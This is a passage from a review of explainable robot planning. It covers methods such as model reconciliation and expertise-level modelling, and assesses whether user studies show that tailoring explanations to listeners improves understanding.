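In simulated scenes with up to ten ambiguous objects, the robot needed one question where a baseline needed at least two, and using its rules made its later answers more accurate. The baseline picked attributes at random, so it was easy to beat. The questions establish which object or time the person means, but not which layer of explanation they want. A robot could also ask whether the person wants to know why it moved the cube or how it knew where the cube was.

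### Supplying only the missing facts

Once the robot knows what the person is asking, it still has to decide how many facts to include. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) compares what the robot knows with what the person thinks it knows. The robot's model, $\mathcal{M}^R$, consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The person has their own version, $\mathcal{M}^H$. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ has the lowest cost in the robot's model, but it puzzles the person because they can see a lower-cost plan in their own.

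An explanation is a set of corrections that brings the person's model closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan is the cheapest in the corrected model, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$:

$$C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal{M}})=C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan, and the right side is the cost of the best plan available. The software searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes them equal.

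In the dishwasher case, suppose every step has the same weight, and the person assumes that the door is open and that the robot could open it while holding a cup. The robot's plan has six steps.

| What the person learns | Shortest plan they can see | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the dishwasher, put the cup in | 4 |
| The door is closed | Go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the dishwasher, open it, put the cup in | 5 |
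| Opening the door takes an empty gripper | Go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the dishwasher, put the cup in | 4 |
| Both facts | Go to the dishwasher, open it, go to the table, pick up the cup, go back, put the cup in | 6 |

The person needs both facts, because either one alone leaves a shorter plan that the robot seems to have overlooked. The explanation leaves out that the cup is used, because the person already knew that when they gave the order.

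The smallest explanation may stop being enough once a person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a Fetch robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this won't see why the robot tucks its arm on the way to deliver a block, and learning that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. But if they later learn that the torso must be low too, they will expect a separate crouch and be puzzled when the robot doesn't do one. Also telling them at the start that tucking lowers the torso would have prevented this.

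Counting facts is also a crude way to choose between explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a decision can have several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are formally equivalent. The smallest explanations would not normally include the experience behind a belief.

An agent trained by reward may have no written list of preconditions to compare. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021), the agent instead learns to predict the results of its actions. The person supplies the actions they expected, and the agent simulates them and presents the first important state on its own route that those actions would not reach. To judge importance, the agent simulates a few random steps and then heads for its goal again. If it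 keeps returning to the same state, that state is important because it is hard to bypass.

The motivating example is a robot that has been told to wash a shirt but takes it out of the washing machine. "Because the shirt was in the washing machine" gives a true reason for the action but explains little, since the person doesn't know about a later step, soaking the shirt before the wash to loosen the dirt.

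### Users with different expertise

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, drop this assumption for people whose models are less detailed than the robot's. Their software starts with the robot's full model and removes details one at a time to produce simpler versions. They assume that the person holds one of these versions, and the software uses the person's question to narrow down which one.

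In one example, a Mars rover returns to its base to recharge before it collects a rock sample. An operator asks why it does not drive straight to the rock. The rover's model includes several battery thresholds and whether its storage is full, and the operator may know about any of these. But they evidently do not know that sampling requires a battery level above 75%, or they would have seen that driving straight to the rock fails. The software therefore discards every version of the model in which that plan would fail.

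It then looks for the smallest explanation that would work for the least informed people who could have asked the question. The same explanation would also show anyone who knew more why the suggestion fails. Here, the rover only needs to give the battery requirement for sampling and can leave out its storage and the other thresholds. Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time when there are many details, so Sreedharan and colleagues also investigate faster approximations.

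This method personalises explanations only to a limited extent, because it learns about people only through the alternatives they propose. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a rover could give its lead designer the number of its battery pack, because the designer would know what that pack can do. But if the designer and a newcomer both suggested driving straight to the rock, the method would give them the same explanation.

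### Shortening a chain of reasoning

When a conclusion rests on a long chain of logical steps, the robot can also cut steps. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, do this for Consensus, a program that infers events such as illegal fishing from ship movements and written reports. They apply up to three rules in order, which gives three levels of simplification:

- Flatten Logic removes trivial steps, such as combining two facts into one statement or repeating a fact that a user supplied.
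- Flatten Rules removes the general rules that connect facts to conclusions.
- Filter Knowledge removes background facts.

Blom and colleagues had people compare pairs of explanations and analysed the ratings of 111 participants. People generally preferred the more detailed version up to a point, but about 65% said that the trivial logical steps added nothing helpful. The general rules helped because they showed how the facts fitted together. One of five defence experts who took a similar survey needed the definition of illegal fishing, which does not have to involve any fish. This suggests that the Baxter robot left out the wrong part when it explained that a toy duck had an irregular surface but omitted the rule about stability.

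Participants valued some background facts more than others. An explanation of a predicted heatwave included the statement that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25, which participants found obvious. In an explanation of asthma caused by a thunderstorm, however, a participant found the humidity level useful. A rule that removes all background facts would remove useful ones too. The study measured only what people preferred, so it does not show which version would help them make a decision.

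Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, instead decide what to include from what a particular person can justify. They treat an explanation as a tree of premises and steps that leads to a claim. A person understands it only if they can justify every premise and every step. The explainer rules out any explanation with a part that it believes the person cannot justify, and chooses between the rest as follows:

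$$E\text{ is better than }E'\text{ if }|N(E)|<|N(E')|,\text{ or if }|N(E)|=|N(E')|\text{ and }|D(E)|<|D(E')|$$

$N(E)$ is the set of premises and steps in an explanation $E$ that the explainer is unsure the person can justify, and $D(E)$ is the set of statements that $E$ derives. The explainer prefers familiar explanations to short ones.

After each explanation, the person reports which parts they can follow. Suppose the kitchen robot says that the door is closed, so it has to go to the dishwasher first. The person accepts that the door is closed but doesn't see why the robot must therefore go to the dishwasher first. This response shows which step needs explaining, so the robot can add that it needs an empty gripper to open the door. If the person had also rejected the premise that the door is closed, the robot could not have told whether they would accept the inference from it. The robot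 can also abandon an explanation and try a different one for the original claim.

Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation can end with the person understanding the claim, provided that the explainer knows at least one explanation the person can follow. The proof requires the person to give truthful feedback, but people often say they understand when they do not. The logic also treats everything an agent believes as true, so it cannot represent a robot that explains a trip by citing its mistaken belief that the dishwasher was closed.

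### When the robot is wrong about the user

Each method takes something for granted about the person, and the likely failure depends on what that is.

| Method | What it takes for granted | What happens if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rule | The person saw and understood earlier explanations | The robot says nothing about an action that still puzzles them |
| HEXAR's fixed rule | The question is about the latest failure | The robot explains a failure they did not ask about |
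| Clarifying questions | The person means the object that best suits the request | The robot suggests the wrong object, and the person corrects it |
| Model reconciliation | The robot knows what the person believes, and they plan as well as it does | The explanation omits a fact they need or repeats one they know |
| Expertise levels | The person's knowledge is incomplete but not false | The explanation may leave a false belief in place |
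| Simplifying a proof | Background facts are common knowledge | The explanation omits a fact they need |
| Personalised logic | The person reports truthfully what they can follow | The robot stops too early or rejects an explanation that would have worked |

A wrong guess in a clarifying question adds one more exchange to the conversation. In one of Mota and Sridharan's dialogues, the robot asks whether it should move the yellow duck, and the person replies that they meant the cylinder. Leaving out a fact is riskier, because the person may not realise that anything is missing. Someone steering the Fetch robot who was never told about its arm could leave it untucked and tip the robot over.

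A robot can reduce this risk by giving an explanation that suits several possible users. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that fit several possible models of the user when the robot does not know which is right. These explanations are longer. If the owner might be unaware of either the closed door or the gripper requirement, the robot has to mention both, even though the owner may already know about one of them.

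*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that an assistive robot cannot realistically know a person's mental model, because describing all of it would be too much work for the person, who may not know that the robot is unaware of an object. The paper proposes a workflow that does not explicitly represent the person's model. With it, the robot can explain differences between its view of the current state of the world and the person's, as well as why a plan is best. For example, if a camera had missed a cup, the robot could report that it knew of no cup on the table, and the person could point it out.

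## Whether tailoring explanations to users improves understanding

Tailoring explanations to each listener takes extra work and sometimes goes wrong, so it is worthwhile only if people understand the robot better than they would from one good explanation given to everyone.

### What a fair test compares

Suppose some owners and guests hear the kitchen robot explain its trip to the dishwasher by its goal, while others hear its belief that the door is closed. They all then predict ten of its later actions. With invented numbers, the average scores might be:

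| Listener | After hearing the goal | After hearing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 5 | 8 |
| Guest | 7 | 6 |

Here the owners learn more from the belief and the guests learn more from the goal. With equal numbers of owners and guests, the overall average depends on how the robot chooses:

| How the robot chooses | Average score |
|---|---|
| The better explanation for each listener | 7.5 |
| The belief for everyone | 7.0 |
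| At random | 6.5 |
| The goal for everyone | 6.0 |
| The worse explanation for each listener | 5.5 |

The two-point difference between the first and last rows shows that the fit between person and explanation matters here. But the second row is more relevant to someone deciding whether to build a robot that tailors its explanations, because telling everyone what the robot believed is much simpler and loses only half a point.

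Tailoring can help only if people differ in which explanation works best for them. If the guests had scored 8 after hearing the belief, the belief would have been best for both groups and tailoring would have gained nothing. In the survey by Kopecka and colleagues, people with a positive attitude to the robot rated all explanations more highly, but that difference alone doesn't mean tailoring would help.

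A fair test also needs the same agent and the same actions in every condition. The explanations should be about equally long and accurate, unless the researchers are tailoring the amount of information. The test should measure understanding, as Das and colleagues did, and not only collect ratings.

### Goals and beliefs for children and adults

*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes an experiment that Kaptein and his colleagues published in 2017. They programmed a humanoid robot as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent and had it explain its actions by either its goals or its beliefs. Adults had a significantly stronger tendency than children to prefer the goal-based explanations.

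This is close to tailoring by layer, because a goal belongs to the decision layer. But the result doesn't mean that children need beliefs, because both groups could prefer goals, with adults preferring them more strongly. One style would then suit everyone. Being an adult also may not reliably predict a preference for goals, since the adults Kopecka and colleagues later surveyed rated beliefs at least as highly. The 2017 comparison also concerns which explanations people liked, not which ones taught them more.

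Kaptein also ran a much longer study, in which children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used a health-support system for two and a half to three months. The system explained why it asked a quiz question, gave a tip or suggested a task. Each child alternated between cognitive explanations, affective explanations and no explanations.

The children followed task suggestions more often when the system gave no explanation. Kaptein also measured motivation by whether they continued a quiz, asked for another tip or requested an explanation, and found no effect on these measures. With several measures, one unexpected result could be due to chance. It could also mean that the children understood the explanations, because a child who knows why the system suggests another quiz may have a reason to decline. Either way, an explanation that people like in a single session may not have the same effect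 after months of use.

### Wording for a social role

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes using a language model to tailor a retirement-home robot's explanations to the listener. The robot keeps a log that links each event to its direct causes. When someone asks about an event, the software looks it up and infers from the wording of the question whether the person is a resident, a relative or a technician. A template turns the log entry into a sentence, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rewrites the sentence for that listener.

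The researchers compared four versions of each explanation, which differed in the information that the language model received. They recruited 30 people, mostly staff at a university electronics department, and had them choose the best version in 12 cases. The cases combined four events with the three roles. Averaged over all the cases, the choices were:

| Information given to the language model | Share of choices |
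|---|---|
| Causes | 6% |
| Causes and question | 6% |
| Causes and role | 16% |
| Causes, question and role | 72% |

The full version was the most popular in every case, with 53% to 100% of the choices. The study directly compared tailored and untailored explanations of the same events, but participants only imagined the roles, and it did not test what they had learned.

The explanations themselves raise further doubts. In one case, a relative asks why the robot detected their father, Jose. The version tailored to the question but not the role answers that Jose was in front of the robot, the room was well lit and his face was in the database. The full version gives the same three reasons in almost the same words, and both call him "your father Jose". Yet 80% chose the full version and nobody chose the other. Such similar wording should not produce so large a difference, so something else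 probably influenced the choices, perhaps the order of the options.

In the version with the role but not the question, the language model often failed to identify whom it was addressing. When a relative asked why Alberto had chosen from the menu, it replied "Good morning, Alberto!" People may have rejected this version because of such mistakes rather than because it was less personal.

The most popular version was also not always faithful to the log. In another case, a relative asks why the robot is moving around their father's room. According to the log, the robot had notified a therapist of the user's need and was now looking for opportunities to do one of its tasks. The full version left out the therapist and added that the robot might remind the father of his medication schedule or help him find something, neither of which was in the log entry. Participants still chose it 87% of the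 time. A real relative would probably have wanted to know about the therapist, but the participants could not check which version was closer to the log.

A robot that tailors explanations to a user's role also has to recognise that role. In a separate test, the 30 participants wrote 90 questions while imagining themselves in the three roles, and the software identified the role correctly for 76 of them (84%, although the paper's conclusion gives 79%). Most of its mistakes were between residents and technicians. A resident could therefore receive an explanation meant for a technician, such as one about the robot's facial recognition system, but the researchers didn't test how people respond to explanations meant for someone else.

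### How much detail to give

An early study gives a reason to question whether beginners should get simpler explanations than experts. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied what people learned about a program that recommended songs. They distinguished the soundness of an explanation from its completeness. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the program. Completeness is how much of the program the explanation describes.

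The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, which used features such as loudness and tempo. The most sound explanations showed examples of these trees. Less sound ones instead showed a single tree that approximated their results, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. The more complete explanations also included the program's confidence and showed more of the similar listeners it had used to find artists. The most complete included an overview of the whole process.

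Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a background in computer science explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness. The participants listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the program had recommended each one. The researchers scored their understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

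People with the most sound and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores. The researchers had expected medium explanations to work best, but most people who received them scored among the lowest. Explanations with high soundness and low completeness also worked badly. People who received them seemed to concentrate on the complicated account of each song and had many unanswered questions. Explanations with high completeness and low soundness led to better understanding, but the people who received them gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant couldn't see why the program kept mentioning only loudness.

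The beginners in this study therefore did best with the explanations that might have seemed least suitable for them. But each group had only four or five people, so a few quick learners could have produced the pattern. A researcher also asked for an explanation after every song, which gave participants a good reason to study material that someone busy in a kitchen might mostly ignore.

#### Two student experiments

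In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) tested whether people with different levels of gaming expertise need different amounts of information. Forty-two people did a simulated search-and-rescue task twice with a robot, which gave them less information in one round and more in the other. Zhou varied the order of the rounds. She used participants' gaming habits and tutorial scores to divide them into 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts.

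Zhou predicted that experts would do better with more information and beginners with less. Every participant received both amounts, so each person tried the explanation predicted to suit them and the one predicted not to. She found no significant interaction between expertise and the amount of information for workload (p = 0.23), team score (p = 0.41), satisfaction (p = 0.37) or trust (p = 0.084), and she did not test understanding.

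The participants' stated preferences are harder to interpret. According to the overall figures, half preferred less information and one-sixth preferred more, but the figures for the separate groups imply that 15 of the 42, more than a third, preferred more. The thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy. Of the 28 people who gave a reason for their preference, 12 mentioned something unrelated to the explanations, such as one robot moving faster, even though the two rounds differed only in the amount of information.

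*How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time* (Ibanez, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at the same university, tested whether explanations should become shorter as users gain practice. Forty students supervised a simulated firefighting robot. When a decision was morally sensitive, such as whether to send a firefighter into a burning building, the robot handed it to the student and explained why.

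Half the students received a full explanation every time. For the others, the explanation became more abstract as the same kind of decision came up again. One began at about 65 words and ended at fewer than 20, with a simpler chart of the factors behind the robot's assessment. The average results were:

| Measure | Full explanations | Increasingly abstract explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (0–7) | 5.38 | 5.53 |
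| Trust in the robot's morality (0–7) | 5.32 | 5.73 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Robot's choices of who should decide that students overruled | 6.0% | 2.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Ibanez suggests that the full explanations may already have met people's needs, or that the robot's behaviour influenced trust more than its explanations did. The rate of overruling doesn't measure understanding, because students could accept the robot's choices out of either well-founded trust or inattention.

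Ibanez contrasts this result with that of Torrey and colleagues (2006), who gave beginners detailed explanations and experts concise ones. She reports that this improved satisfaction and performance. The results may differ because her own participants were all students of similar ages and education. Her robot also adapted only to how often a decision had come up, so two people who had learned very different amounts would have received the same explanation.

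### Sentences, trees and heatmaps

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) of Georgia Tech compared three forms of explanation in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*. Seventeen people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, a navigation assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a heatmap that highlighted parts of the scene. Every participant used all three forms.

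After the first task, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these mentioned an irrelevant factor, such as the time of day, which participants knew was a warning sign. People ranked sentences first, heatmaps second and trees last. They also accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with heatmaps. The task may have favoured sentences, because an irrelevant reason is easy to notice when the assistant states it in words.

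Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that explanations need to be personalised, but differences like those they found would appear even if the same form of explanation were best for everyone. More than a quarter of their participants did at least as well with another form as with sentences, and people's favourite form was often not the one that helped them most.

Suppose everyone had a 20% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion when it was explained by a sentence and a 30% chance when it was explained by a tree. If each person saw ten wrong suggestions in each form, about 40% of people would do at least as well with trees by chance. To show that people really differ, the researchers could check whether the form that suited each person in the first half of the experiment also suited them in the second.

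#### Liking one form and learning from another

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) measured understanding more directly. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them four short videos of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, and asked them to predict what the car would do next. Participants then received an explanation of the car's complete set of driving rules and made the predictions again.

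Each person received the rules in one of four forms, which were a decision tree, a text, a simplified text or a short computer program. All four described the same rules. The researchers counted correct predictions and also calculated a score that took confidence into account:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

For question $i$, $\delta$ is 1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Predictions made after the explanation are marked $a$, and those made before it are marked $b$. Suppose someone gets three of the four questions right both times, but their confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on every question. Their score is $(3-1)\times0.8-(3-1)\times0.4=0.8$, even though their predictions haven't improved. The simple count is therefore the clearer measure of what people learned.

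By that count, decision trees worked best. After adjusting for their earlier predictions, people given the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those given the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those given the original text. Both differences were statistically significant.

Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The usefulness questions included whether the agent would improve their performance, so people misjudged which form would help them. But they rated the tree, like both texts, as significantly easier to use than the program. None of the forms made a significant difference to trust.

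Tambwekar and Gombolay did not tailor the explanations, but they looked for differences between people that could justify tailoring. The more computer science experience participants had, the worse the texts did relative to the tree and the program, in both prediction scores and ratings. These relative differences don't establish whether beginners predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree, or whether the tree's advantage was only smaller for them. If it was only smaller, everyone should get the tree. Only 46 participants reported any experience with computer science, and they rated that experience themselves.

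Participants' reported preference for learning from pictures or words had no significant influence on any of the results, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing a form of explanation. The half of participants who had seen the car crash in an introductory video had a worse attitude to the agent, but their predictions were not significantly worse.

Trees came last in the first study's rankings but led to the best predictions in the second. One likely reason is that people needed the explanations for different purposes. A sentence is enough for judging a single suggestion, whereas a tree shows which conditions lead to each action, so people can apply it to situations they haven't seen. A person's task may therefore be a better basis than their personal characteristics for choosing the form of an explanation.

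### Adapting to how people are doing

A system can also adjust its explanations while people use it. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe an assistant by Silva and colleagues (2024) that chose explanations by balancing each person's preferences against their performance. People were less likely to follow advice they should have rejected than when the assistant considered only their preferences. This fits the finding that people often misjudge which explanations help them.

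It also shows that how a system tailors its explanations can matter. But the comparison is between two kinds of tailoring, so it doesn't by itself show that either is better than giving everyone the single form that works best on average.

Verhagen and colleagues (2023) adapted explanations to users' trust, workload and performance. According to Ibanez, these personalised explanations could significantly increase satisfaction and trust. However, adapting to performance sometimes made people do worse at the task, because detailed explanations took longer to process. A robot that responds to someone's mistakes with more information may therefore give them more to read when they are short of time.

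Zhou found that the amount of information had no significant effect on workload, but people with a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations. If a robot detects that someone is struggling, it might do better to wait than to explain more.

### How to interpret the lack of benefit

The experiments that fitted explanations to people mostly measured something other than understanding. Those that tested understanding did not fit the explanations to people.

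| Study | What varied | Fitted to the individual? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein, 2017 experiment | Goals or beliefs | No, compared age groups | Preference |
| *Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior* | Wording and content | Yes, to an imagined role and question | Preference |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Soundness and completeness | No | Understanding |
| Zhou | Amount of information | No, compared levels of expertise | Team score and ratings |
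| Ibanez | Abstraction | Only to the number of repetitions | Trust and satisfaction |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | Form | No | Acceptance of wrong advice |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Form | No | Prediction |

The Delft results are therefore weak evidence against tailoring. One problem is that the samples were small. In Ibanez's experiment, satisfaction was 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale with the increasingly abstract explanations. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 points lower to 0.34 points higher, which is compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. Zhou had more measurements because everyone tried both versions, but she compared groups of only 12 to 16 people.

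The explanations may also have been too similar. Zhou's two versions shared some information, and average satisfaction with both was above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. In Ibanez's experiment, a student who saw a kind of decision only twice would never have seen the shortest explanations for it.

Another possibility is that the robots adapted to the wrong characteristics. Someone who often plays video games may know nothing about search and rescue, and Zhou found only a weak correlation (0.2) between how often people played and how well they scored. An explanation should depend on which facts about the robot a person is missing. Sreedharan and colleagues' method for the Mars rover is at least designed to infer this from the person's question.

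Tailoring to a relevant characteristic helps only if the robot can recognise that characteristic. In the invented example with owners and guests, suppose the robot identified 84% of each group correctly, the same rate as the software for the retirement home. Its listeners would score about 7.2 on average, compared with 7.0 if everyone heard the belief. If the robot was right less than 75% of the time, tailoring would lower the average score below 7.0.

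It is also possible that tailoring really had no benefit in these tasks. If one clear explanation gives everybody what they need, tailoring cannot improve on it. The high satisfaction in both Delft experiments fits this account, but the experiment with the decision trees showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding.

The positive results from the retirement-home study and from Verhagen and colleagues deserve the same caution, since they concern preferences, satisfaction and trust.

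Studies measure understanding in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine. Love and colleagues report that a 2025 systematic review they wrote with others found no standard way to measure understanding in human-robot interaction. One study may count predictions while another scores what people say about the system, so if only one finds a benefit, the difference could come from the tests rather than the explanations.

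The review also found too few studies that follow people over time. This is a particular problem for tailoring, because a single session can't show when a person no longer needs to hear a fact. The review found only one evaluation outside a controlled setting, a study by Love and colleagues with a robot in a public place. Kaptein's trial with children ran for months in everyday use, but it measured motivation rather than understanding.

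There is even less evidence about tailoring by layer. Kaptein's comparison of goals and beliefs covers two of the layers, but it measured only which explanations people preferred. None of these studies tested whether some people learn more from an agent's decision, others from its beliefs, and others from the experience behind those beliefs.
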